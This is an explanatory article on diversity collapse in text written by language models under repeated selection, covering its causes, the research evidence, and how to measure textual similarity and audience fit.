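# Diversity Collapse in Language-Model Text Under Repeated Selection

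## What diversity collapse is and where it arises

Diversity collapse is a marked fall in the variety of wording, ideas or both in a set of texts over rounds of generation, selection or training. Selection means keeping, copying or training on some texts because of a score, rank or vote. The subject mainly concerns text, such as advertisements or product ideas, that language models write in bulk and that people or other models then sort.

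Suppose a company asks a language model for 150 slogans for a new smartphone, none longer than six words. Judges, who may be people or other models, pick the twenty they like best. The model rewrites those twenty into 150 new slogans, the judges pick again, and the company repeats this for several rounds. By the end, most of the slogans are variations on the idea that the future fits in your hand. Each one is short, clear and usable, but the company has roughly one idea in 150 versions, even though the judges never selected slogans for being similar.

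People seldom repeat one another exactly on such a task. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026), 95 people wrote 659 slogans for an imaginary smartphone, and 650 were unique, though changing one word is enough to make a slogan unique. Diversity collapse also occurs outside language models. *Slogatron* (2018) describes a program that bred slogans with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, and notes that such algorithms commonly end up with many near-copies of one solution.

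### How a language model writes and learns

A language model is a probability distribution over texts, so it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. In sampling, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a program draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the text is complete. Two samples from the same prompt usually differ, but if a few texts have most of the probability, they will appear repeatedly.

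Users can adjust how the program draws each token. A higher temperature flattens the distribution over next tokens, so rarer ones come up more often, while a temperature near zero makes the program take the most probable token almost every time. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) raised both settings and varied the prompt, but the models' book reviews still covered a narrower range of opinion than human reviews on Goodreads.

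Developers shape the distribution in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate a smaller set of chosen answers. Preference training makes it more likely to write what human or machine judges preferred, either by reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring text, or by training directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

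The later stages tend to narrow the distribution. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two model lines that went through every stage kept 38% and 34% of the pretrained model's variety of meaning. Some of this narrowing is intended. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's programs used fewer different algorithms than human solutions did, but those algorithms tended to be correct and efficient. The same tendency looks worse in the book reviews, where models strongly praised books that had divided human readers.

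### Four meanings of lost diversity

Researchers use phrases like "loss of diversity" for four different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

A single model may repeat itself because it puts most of its probability on a few outputs, which is usually called mode collapse. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among the 50 responses was above 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. This gap overstates the repetition, because answers to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored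 above 0.8. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for shared topic and format.

Research on product ideas has found a similar pattern. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that independent sessions with a model tend to produce less varied ideas than independent people do. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a sharp drop in variety when each idea came from a separate session, presumably because a model writing a long list can avoid repeating ideas already on it.

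Different models may also give similar answers, in which case buying text from five companies adds less variety than one would expect. Jiang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, shared whole phrases in a description of iPhone cases. Two models also gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth, though this is less surprising because both were versions of Qwen. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Some answers compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, but many of the rarer comparisons appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors.

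People's texts can grow more alike when many writers rely on the same model, even though each writer may well end up with a better text. Karouzos and colleagues cite experiments in which co-writing with a model reduced the variety of content, and in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas less distinct from one another. This can happen without any selection, because the writers all draw on the same distribution.

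Finally, a single pool of texts can become less diverse than it was in earlier rounds, as in the slogan case. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test in which model agents propose and refine investment hypotheses, deepseek-v4.1-flash was down to an average of six hypotheses by round 6, while gpt-6.1-sol still had about 15. With two of the four models, the candidates within a round also grew more alike as the agents turned to small adjustments of earlier ideas. Runs with less similar ideas tended to end with a higher pool score (the rank correlation between similarity and score was -0.43 across 28 runs), though stronger models may produce both more varied ideas and higher scores.

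Whether diversity appears to collapse can depend on which pool a researcher measures. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that proposals became more varied over the rounds of a single debate between models, while the pool across separate runs became less varied. A researcher who measured only one debate would therefore have reported growing diversity.

### Wording and ideas

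The variety of wording and the variety of ideas can change independently. "Tomorrow, in your pocket" and "The future fits your hand" share almost no words but express the same idea. Karouzos and colleagues measured both kinds of variety in stories written by Olmo 3. The variety of word sequences was 0.23 for the pretrained model and 0.80 for a version trained to reason before answering, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

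Wording can also become more uniform while the ideas stay varied. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors and explanations of them with AI help. The AI's polishing made the wording more uniform, but the ideas kept the extra variety that came from working in one's native language. Whether that is a serious loss depends on what the texts are for. It matters less to a company choosing a product, which cares mostly about the ideas, than to a reader of poems, who has good reason to care about the wording.

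### The loop

The slogan company runs a loop in which it generates texts, scores them, keeps some, and then copies the kept texts, rewrites them or retrains the model on them. Working systems use all three methods. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), a judge model scores each candidate, and the program copies the best unchanged into the next generation and writes new variants guided by the judge's assessment. In *COMIC* (2026), a critic model compares comedy sketch scripts in pairs, and its feedback guides a rewrite of the weaker one.

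Retraining is more complicated. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did it for advertisements. Using past ads that differed only in their text, Meta trained a scoring model to predict which text drew more clicks, then trained a language model, AdLlama, to write text that scored well. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, click-through rates were 6.7% higher than with a model trained only to imitate good ads. Advertisers also created 18.5% more ad variations, but this count doesn't measure how different the variations were. This is one pass through the loop, which closes if clicks on AdLlama's own ads are used to train the next scoring model.

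Diversity can be lost at any step. If the model's drafts cluster around a few ideas, the pool is narrow before scoring begins. Scoring narrows it further when all the scores reflect one taste. The cut-off can also remove an idea entirely. For example, if the top 20 of 150 slogans are kept and the only one that mentions battery life ranks 21st, that idea is lost. Copying then fills the empty places with variants of the selected drafts.

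Rewriting can make a pool of texts less diverse even when no judge selects among them. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, a model rewrote each of 100 product ideas twice, making it bolder each time. The researchers expected this to help, but diversity fell greatly. A plausible explanation is that the model makes products bolder in the same few ways, so quite different ideas become more similar.

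Retraining probably has the most lasting effect, because it changes the distribution that all later drafts come from. A company that has only copied and rewritten drafts can discard its pool and generate new drafts from the original model. After retraining, it can do this only if it kept the original model.

### Drift, selection and model collapse

A pool can also narrow through drift, which is change in its make-up caused by random resampling, with no preference for any text. If a lottery replaced the slogan judges and drew twenty slogans from the twenty in the pool, allowing repeats, on average about seven of the originals would be missing afterwards, and copying alone could never bring them back.

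Model collapse is the loss of rare forms when models train on text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave the term its best-known definition, in which rare forms vanish first and later generations settle on a distribution with very little spread. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. The models became clearly worse at predicting real text when none of the original text was retained, but only slightly worse when a random 10% of it was retained in each generation. No judge picked among the outputs, but the experiment was not pure drift because the sampling method favoured probable continuations.

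Diversity collapse can remove specific words. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, recalls earlier machine translation experiments in which repeated training eliminated *présidentes*, the French feminine plural of "president", a word that was rare but is correct and sometimes necessary.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers, and some of those definitions have nothing to do with variety. They point out that many of the alarming results assume developers delete all earlier data after each round, which they consider unrealistic. They still take the threat to rare forms seriously.

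Selection differs from drift because the survivors depend on the judge. Under pure drift, a slogan's chance of eventually taking over the pool equals its initial share of the pool. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a generator that retrains only on outputs that users picked. They proved that it converges on the highest-scoring outputs the first model could produce, and that everything else dies out. The result is a theorem with small experiments on images and artificial data, so it gives no rate for text. It does imply that giving the judge more candidates per pick strengthens selection, whereas a larger pool slows drift.

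To tell the causes apart, a researcher needs a run without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes this neutral condition for populations of model agents because of a weakness in an earlier experiment on cooperation. In that experiment, the top half of the agents survived each generation, but the changes might have come from a bias in how models wrote new strategies, regardless of which agents survived. The slogan company could run the same check by choosing its winners at random. If the pool narrowed just as fast, the judges' taste would not be the main cause.

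### Why scores miss the loss

Scoring texts one at a time doesn't measure how varied they are as a set. Twenty different slogans that each score 8 out of 10 have the same average as twenty copies of one slogan that scores 8. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) describe an idea as valuable partly because it differs from whatever else the system would have written. Their experiments, which include slogans of at most six words, therefore measure quality for each text and diversity over pools of 150.

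Comparing texts in pairs does not solve the problem, because each result records only which of two stories the judge prefers and gives no information about the rest of the pool. In the Olmo 3 experiments of Karouzos and colleagues, the fully trained models' stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the pretrained model's, while variety of meaning fell by 63%. Average win rates in a tournament don't measure variety either, because without draws the average is always one half, whether the entrants are all different or nearly identical.

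Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes this happening in a recommendation system. Its accuracy figures stayed good while it showed users more and more repetitive content, and the team confirmed the problem only after one to two weeks, by measuring the spread of the outputs directly. Pandey gives no production data for the case. In an accompanying simulation, the output shrinks from 20 categories to 3 while accuracy stays almost flat. Pandey fixed the accuracy in advance, so the simulation illustrates how accuracy figures can fail to reveal a collapse, but it cannot show how common this is. The slogan company could miss a collapse in the same way if it keeps only its judges' scores. It would have to compare the slogans with one another and with those from earlier rounds to detect a loss of variety.

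## Measuring how similar texts are

The slogan company needs one number for how alike two texts are and another for how varied a whole pool is. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 embedding-based measures of variety and found that researchers had published the same calculation under several names and had also used a single name for different calculations. Much of the argument over how badly language models repeat themselves is about which measure to use and what to compare the results with.

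### Overlap in wording

The simplest measures count repeated words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct-n score of a pool is

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word runs, or n-grams, in a pool of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. "The future fits your hand" and "The future fits your pocket" contain eight two-word runs, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 5/8, or 0.625. A pool that never repeats an n-gram scores 1. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares such scores on news summaries, adds the values for n = 1 to 4, so the maximum total is 4.

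Overlap scores compare texts in pairs. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is based on the share of one text's n-grams, up to four words long, that also occur in the other. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score over all pairs in a pool. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The two slogans above share four of their five words in order, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.8.

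A quick way to measure repetition in a text is to compress it with a program such as gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier appearance. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so a higher ratio means more repetition. It correlates strongly with most of the slower n-gram counts. Not every paper reports it in this direction. In *SPA* (2026), which compares methods for rewriting articles into training text, lower values mean more repetition.

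None of these scores measures whether two texts express the same idea. "Tomorrow, in your pocket" and "The future fits your hand" express a similar idea, but their ROUGE-L score is only 0.22 because the one word they share is "your".

### Embeddings and effective numbers

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, 384 of them in the model that Su and colleagues mainly used. Its developers train it so that texts with related content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

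cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖, the length of a, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The same formula can compare a text with a description of its intended readers, which raises problems of its own. The homogeneity of a pool of n texts is the mean over all pairs:

homogeneity = (sum of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Average similarity is easy to compute but hard to interpret. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) took an alternative from ecology, the effective number of species in a habitat. A forest of ten equally common species has an effective number of 10. If one of the ten makes up nearly all the trees, the effective number is little more than 1.

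To compute the Vendi score, one fills an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every text to every other, including itself, divides each entry by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. The eigenvalues describe how the pool divides among independent directions. One large eigenvalue means that the texts mostly point the same way, and many equal ones mean that they spread out. Because they are never negative and add up to 1, they can stand in for the shares of species:

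Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all the texts are identical, to n, when all are unrelated. If a person or a model has already labelled the idea in each text, no embedding is necessary. With pₖ as the share of texts that express idea k,

effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

If two of three texts are identical and the third is unrelated to them, the three pairwise cosines are 1, 0 and 0, so homogeneity is 1/3. The rows of K are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the eigenvalues of K/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Then −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ is 0.637, and exp(0.637) is about 1.89, so the pool is slightly less varied than two unrelated texts would be. The formula for labelled ideas gives the same result because the shares are also 2/3 and 1/3.

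The measures come apart in larger pools and with realistic similarities.

| Pool | Homogeneity | Vendi score | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 identical texts and 1 unrelated text | 0.33 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 200 copies of one text and 100 of an unrelated text | 0.55 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 20 slogans with 20 different ideas, every pair at 0.7 | 0.70 | 4.2 | 20 |

Homogeneity rises from 0.33 to 0.55 even though the proportions stay the same, because the average leaves out each text's comparison with itself, which has a large effect in a pool of three. The last row shows a bigger problem for the Vendi score, which depends entirely on the similarities used to compute it. Slogans for one phone share a topic and a format, so their cosines are high even when every idea is different, and the score falls far below the number of ideas.

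Averages also become less sensitive to added variety as a pool grows more varied. When a large pool of texts is split evenly among unrelated ideas, going from 2 ideas to 4 lowers homogeneity from about 0.5 to 0.25, but going from 20 to 40 lowers it only from about 0.05 to 0.025. The Vendi score doubles in both cases.

Su and colleagues tested how much such weaknesses matter in practice. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and varied one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were divided among them, or how far apart the topics were. They then scored each measure on how well it put the sets in the right order, with 1 as a perfect score. A measure called graph entropy averaged 0.88 and the Vendi score 0.77. Mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus homogeneity, did clearly worse, and Su and colleagues advise against it. It did better with a different embedding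 model, so this advice may not apply in every setting. The ranking also comes from sets of 10,000 encyclopedia sentences and may not hold for 150 slogans.

Researchers also have to choose how much weight to give rare ideas. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores with different "orders", where lower orders give rare ideas more weight. In the three-text example, order 2 gives 1.8 and infinite order, which depends only on the largest share, gives 1.5. Lower orders suit a researcher concerned about losing rare ideas, while higher orders are more useful if the concern is one idea taking over.

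### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues measured homogeneity and found that a model's answers to the same request usually have an average similarity above 0.8. Their requests came from a collection of 26,000 open-ended questions that real users had asked a chatbot. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, and used an OpenAI embedding model to compare them.

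They also tried min-p, a sampling rule meant to increase variety by adjusting the cut-off for unlikely words to the model's confidence. The most extreme repetition became rarer, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

The researchers were more worried about the similarity between different models. Besides calculating the average similarity, they pooled all the models' answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. If every model wrote distinctively, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. Their best-known illustration is a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time, which they described as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

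The threshold of 0.8 has no theoretical basis. It looks high compared with the scores for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs contain answers to different requests. Jiang and colleagues now describe these scores as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues asked how similar two answers to the same request would be if they expressed different ideas. They used answers from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. Pairs of answers to unrelated requests had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8, so 0.8 looks extraordinary against that baseline.

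The share of same-request pairs with different ideas that exceed 0.8 similarity depends on how those pairs are identified. One method used an algorithm to group the embeddings for 50 requests into clusters, then compared answers across clusters. The median similarity was 0.72, and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The other method used a language model to read the answers to 15 requests and label the main idea in each, without using embeddings. The median was 0.70, and 20% of pairs exceeded 0.8. A metaphor about a river and a metaphor about a thief can therefore pass the threshold for "convergence" simply because both are short, polished sentences about time.

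Real pairs still exceeded the threshold 1.9 times as often under the clustering and 3.1 times as often under the labels. Those ratios use the 61.2% from the min-p test. The ordinary answers were at least as repetitive, so the true ratios may be somewhat higher. All the answers in the stricter baseline also come from models. If the models share habits of phrasing, those habits have already raised the baseline and hidden some real convergence.

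The count of eight models has a similar problem. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between the two extremes, but nobody has calculated what count 25 properly varied writers would produce.

The counts do not support the two-cluster description. The river accounted for 80.5% of the 750 metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, and the weaver for 13.6%. In the original answers, the river's share was 90.2%, and weaving appeared in 3.3%. The effective number of comparisons in the new answers was 6.23, but much of that variety came from the 132 answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give.

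Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas averaged 3.34.

Given the critique, a cosine of 0.8 does not demonstrate conceptual collapse, and the size of the effect is uncertain, but the answers are still repetitive. In the newer models, similarity within a model averaged 0.805 over the twelve topics, which is consistent with the original report, although the models and requests differed. The count of rivers also shows repetition, without relying on embeddings. A single model's answers are concentrated on fewer ideas than the request allows, but neither study can show whether they are more concentrated than people's answers.

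A matched human baseline would require many people to answer the same requests, one answer each, at similar length. It would show, for example, whether 80% of people also choose a river. They might, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, and the models would then be reproducing a human habit. If only 20% did, the models would be less varied than the people whose writing they may replace. Even identical answers need this check, because people who complete "as busy as a ..." will often give the same word. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

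### What embeddings measure besides ideas

Even with a good baseline, a cosine score combines several kinds of similarity. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers from the Artificial Hivemind data, first for overall similarity and a day later for meaning and form separately. In one pair, both answers explain what a linear graph is in mathematics. One is long, with headings and lists, and the other is a few short paragraphs with a definition that contradicts its own example. The pair's cosine was 0.852, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

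Across the 90 pairs, the rank correlation between whole-answer cosine and rated similarity of meaning was 0.417, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely. A sentence-level method reached 0.606. It matches each sentence to the closest one in the other answer, averages the cosines in each direction, and combines the two averages. Both methods used the same embedding model, so much of the first method's weakness probably comes from representing a whole answer as one list of numbers. The sample is small, and the gap between the correlations could be smaller or larger in another sample.

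Some aspects of form affect the cosine more than others. In a larger set of 500 pairs, the cosine had a correlation of about 0.53 with similarity of grammar (the mix of nouns, verbs and so on), 0.14 with similarity in the use of lists, and 0.08 with similarity of length, although lists and length matter a good deal to people judging form. Similarity of grammar also correlates with rated similarity of meaning, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.53 reflects grammar itself rather than meaning.

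In a pilot for Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026), a measure of spread between embeddings ranked ernie-4.5 as the model with the most unusual content, but most of the distance came from its wordiness and formatting. When Parikh restricted answers to one word, ernie-4.5 was among the more conventional half of the models. This seems at odds with the weak correlation for length that Qiu and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the influence of style varies with the embedding model and with how much the texts differ in style.

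One way to reduce that influence is to have a single model summarise the key points of every text and then compare the summaries, which all share one style. Ghods, Liu and colleagues discuss this method in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a student class project. They report that the gap between human and model stories disappeared once the models were given a short part of a human story to continue. They add that their results reveal more about flaws in the measures than about homogenization, which seems right.

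The choice of similarity measure can reverse a conclusion about trends. Qiu and colleagues compared fifteen open models from five families, one per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Answers from different models moved 10% closer together when measured by whole-answer embeddings, but 9.6% further apart when measured by sentence matching. Their stock closing phrases, such as "I hope this helps", diverged much more. Repetition within a single model grew on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The models also differed in size from year to year, so the cause of these changes is unknown.

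To put unlike measures on one scale, Qiu and colleagues calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where each D is an average distance: between randomly chosen answers, between two models' answers to the same request, and between one model's own answers to it. N is 1 when another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 when it is no closer than a random answer. Across 18 models, N was 0.905 for embeddings, 0.805 for sentence matching and 0.341 for BLEU. The high value for sentence matching suggests that the shared content is more than an artefact of whole-answer embeddings. Different models do tend to make similar points, in noticeably different words.

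### Counting exact matches

If answers are short enough, researchers can count how many match instead of using embeddings. AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same?* did this with lists of 100 events. Two lists from ChatGPT shared 18 events on average, slightly more than the 14 shared by a list from ChatGPT and one from Gemini.

Parikh applied the idea on a much larger scale in a census that began in July 2026 with 44 models and 31 prompts. By October it covered 105 models and 96 prompts. Nearly all the prompts have the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times, and a program counted identical words after standardizing plurals and spelling.

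The models answered "oak" for 95% of the trees and "hammer" for 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Word frequency doesn't explain this concentration. The top answer averaged 63%, but it would have averaged 12% if the models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to how common the words are in English.

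Ketchup was the condiment that models named most often, and 91% of the other condiments they named were mustard. Adding more models to a pool therefore adds less variety than you would expect from the number of models.

Parikh also scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given everyone else's:

surprisal = −log₂((c + 1) / (N + V))

Here c is the number of times other models gave the answer, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers in the category. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely. Model averages ran from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. A model can score high by repeating an unusual answer or by varying its answers. Claude Fable 5 chose gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, which other models rarely did. Several others, including Phi-4, scored high largely because their answers varied from run to run, and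 at a temperature of zero their answers moved back towards the common choices.

The census also compares models with people, which the Artificial Hivemind did not. Psychologists have long recorded which examples people name for everyday categories, and 20 of those categories match Parikh's. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers, while people's most common answer made up 36% of their first responses. For trees, oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The main exception was "country", where 66% of the American participants named the United States.

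Pooling eight answers per model mixes repetition within a model with agreement between models, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote, the same as each person. On the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

This is stronger evidence than any cosine similarity that models converge more than people do, but the comparison isn't perfectly matched. The people were US undergraduates from around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used each person's first. A broader group would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap. The one-word format also has some effect. Removing it left oak at 95% but changed the favourite painter from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. A narrow choice of trees is only indirect evidence about slogans or stories, where a writer combines many choices and could be conventional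 in some and original in others.

### What a sound measurement needs

Every similarity score needs a baseline of texts that answer the same request in the same format, but were produced without the suspected cause of the similarity. The slogan company needs slogans that people wrote for the same phone to learn whether its model's output is less varied than people's. To learn whether its judges narrowed the pool, it needs the first-round slogans and the run with randomly chosen winners. The pools being compared must also be the same size, because an effective number can't exceed the number of texts. Even a well-measured loss of variety may be harmless. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that whether uniform output is a problem depends on the task, and for an arithmetic problem, identical answers are desirable.

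Wording and ideas need separate measures. Distinct n-grams or a compression ratio are enough for wording. For ideas, labels are easier to interpret than cosines, but the effective number depends on whether somebody decides that a river and a tide count as one idea or two. Using a language model as the labeller is cheap but slightly circular. In the twelve-topic test of Schaeffer and colleagues, the labelling model failed to classify 20% of the ordinary answers, and up to 45% when the prompt asked for something less expected. This gap is serious because a study of variety most needs to count the unusual answers. The company should have people label a sample of the slogans and check how often they agree with the model.

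The texts should also be equally long, because longer texts repeat more n-grams regardless of who wrote them. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports an n-gram diversity of 2.64 out of 4 for full news articles of about 450 words, and 3.04 for the first three sentences of the same articles. Comparing long model texts with short human ones would therefore show a "collapse" of that size even if the texts differed only in length.

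The usual remedy is to cut every text to the same length. For its diversity scores, *SPA* drops texts under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. This makes the scores comparable but discards the text after that point, which in a story may include the plot. Adding a shorter source to the comparison also means recalculating the old scores. This is hardly a problem for slogans of at most six words, but the company would face it if it compared product descriptions.

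## Measuring how closely text fits an audience profile

The slogan company may want different slogans for different customers, such as night-shift nurses, students and retired hikers. It then has to check that each slogan still suits its intended customers after several rounds of selection. To do this, it needs to compare each slogan with an audience profile, which describes the people the slogan is for. Homogeneity and effective numbers don't measure this fit, because they only compare texts with one another.

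### Describing an audience

Researchers often call such a profile a persona, and they build personas from very different material. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models that compete for the approval of simulated readers, uses 20 biographies and repeats its experiments with demographic profiles. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, uses lists of attributes to describe invented people, such as a 31-year-old liberal atheist from Russia who earns €90,000 a year as an AI researcher in Germany. *TextBO* (2025), a method for improving advertising images over several rounds, uses people's answers to 500 survey questions, about 50,000 tokens per person.

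Past writing can also serve as a profile. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) gave each simulated user a display name, a short bio and up to five earlier posts. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) described customers by their writing habits, such as how often they ask questions, hedge or write in capitals.

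There are two main ways to use a profile. One is to write out any scores as sentences, then run the profile through the same embedding model as the messages. The other is to put the profile in a language model's instructions and have the model react as the person it describes.

### Audience fit

With embeddings, audience fit is

audience fit = (mean cosine of messages with their own profile) − (mean cosine of messages with the other profiles)

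A positive value means messages are closer to their intended audience than to other audiences. Zero means shuffling the messages among the audiences would make no difference on average.

The subtraction is necessary because advertisements and biographies differ in genre, and this difference alone may give a slogan a low cosine similarity with a nurse's biography. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes this problem in American political texts, where embeddings reflected whether a text was a tweet or a bill as well as its topic.

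Suppose the cosine of message i with profile j is g + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ, where g is the effect of the two genres, aᵢ is how close message i is to profiles in general, bⱼ is how close profile j is to messages in general, and eᵢⱼ is specific to the pair. If every profile has the same number of messages, the first three terms contribute equally to both means, so the subtraction removes them. This holds only for the whole set; for a single message, a vague biography that resembles everything can still distort the result.

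Konnelly and colleagues published the closest precedent. Their eight simulated customers, including an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, all talked to customer-service agents, so even different customers' conversations were very similar. For each customer, they took the mean similarity among that customer's conversations and subtracted the mean similarity between those conversations and other customers'. Comparing conversations with each other avoids the difference in genre between a profile and a text, but it requires several texts for each audience.

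An invented example shows why the raw cosine can mislead. In round 1, the company's slogans are "Still charged when your shift ends" for the nurses, "Lectures, lab, party, one charge" for the students and "Finds the trail without a signal" for the hikers. By round 5, they are "One charge for your whole day", "Your whole day, one charge" and "Your whole day on one charge".

| Invented values | Round 1 | Round 5 |
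|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with own profile | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mean cosine with other profiles | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Audience fit | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Homogeneity of the slogans | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The slogans have moved closer to every profile, perhaps because all three biographies describe a busy day. They are now interchangeable, but if the company tracked only the cosine similarity between each slogan and its own profile, it would conclude that its tailoring had improved.

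Audience fit doesn't replace a measure of variety. Fifty near-copies of the nurses' slogan and fifty of the students' could have high audience fit even though they contain only one idea for each audience.

How large audience fit can be also depends on how similar the profiles are. A message's cosines with two profiles can't differ by more than √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine between the profiles. This limit is about 0.89 when c is 0.6, but only 0.2 when c is 0.98, so a low audience fit may mean that the profiles are nearly the same. The company should keep the profiles fixed from round to round, because changing them can change the limit.

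Another option is to remove genre from the embeddings before comparing them. *The Medium Is Not the Message* did this by finding and deleting the directions that predict a text's source, which made clusters follow subject matter more closely. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Gao (2026) tested methods that don't require source labels. These methods made the embeddings more useful on average, but nonlinear classifiers could still recover much of the unwanted information. Deletion is also risky when measuring audience fit, because it could remove style, which may be the main way a writer adapts to an audience.

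### Recovering the profile from the text

A researcher can train a classifier on texts written for known profiles, then check how often it identifies the profile a new text was written for. This avoids having to compare a slogan with a biography.

Roytburg and Ippolito did this with posts and comments from a simulated social network. Five open-weight models played users whose profiles came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Using only words and short strings of characters, a classifier picked the right persona out of 43 for 32.6% of the texts, compared with 2.3% by chance. A similar classifier picked the right model out of the five for 92% of the texts.

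They also averaged the word use of each combination of model and persona and found which other combination was most similar. In 92% of cases (a separate result, coincidentally the same number), it was the same model playing a different persona. Random matching would give that result about 20% of the time if every model played every persona. The personas had a detectable effect on the text, but the models had a much stronger one. A company that uses one model to write for three audiences may therefore get three variations on that model's usual style.

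Konnelly and colleagues found even weaker differences when they described customers in the usual way, with adjectives and example phrases. Across nine text models, two conversations by the same customer were more similar than two by different customers only 40% to 57% of the time (chance would give 50%). Some models fell below 50%, probably because different customers sometimes acted out the same scenario, while each customer's own conversations all used different ones. Explicit instructions about writing habits raised the best result to 67% but barely helped the Gemini models.

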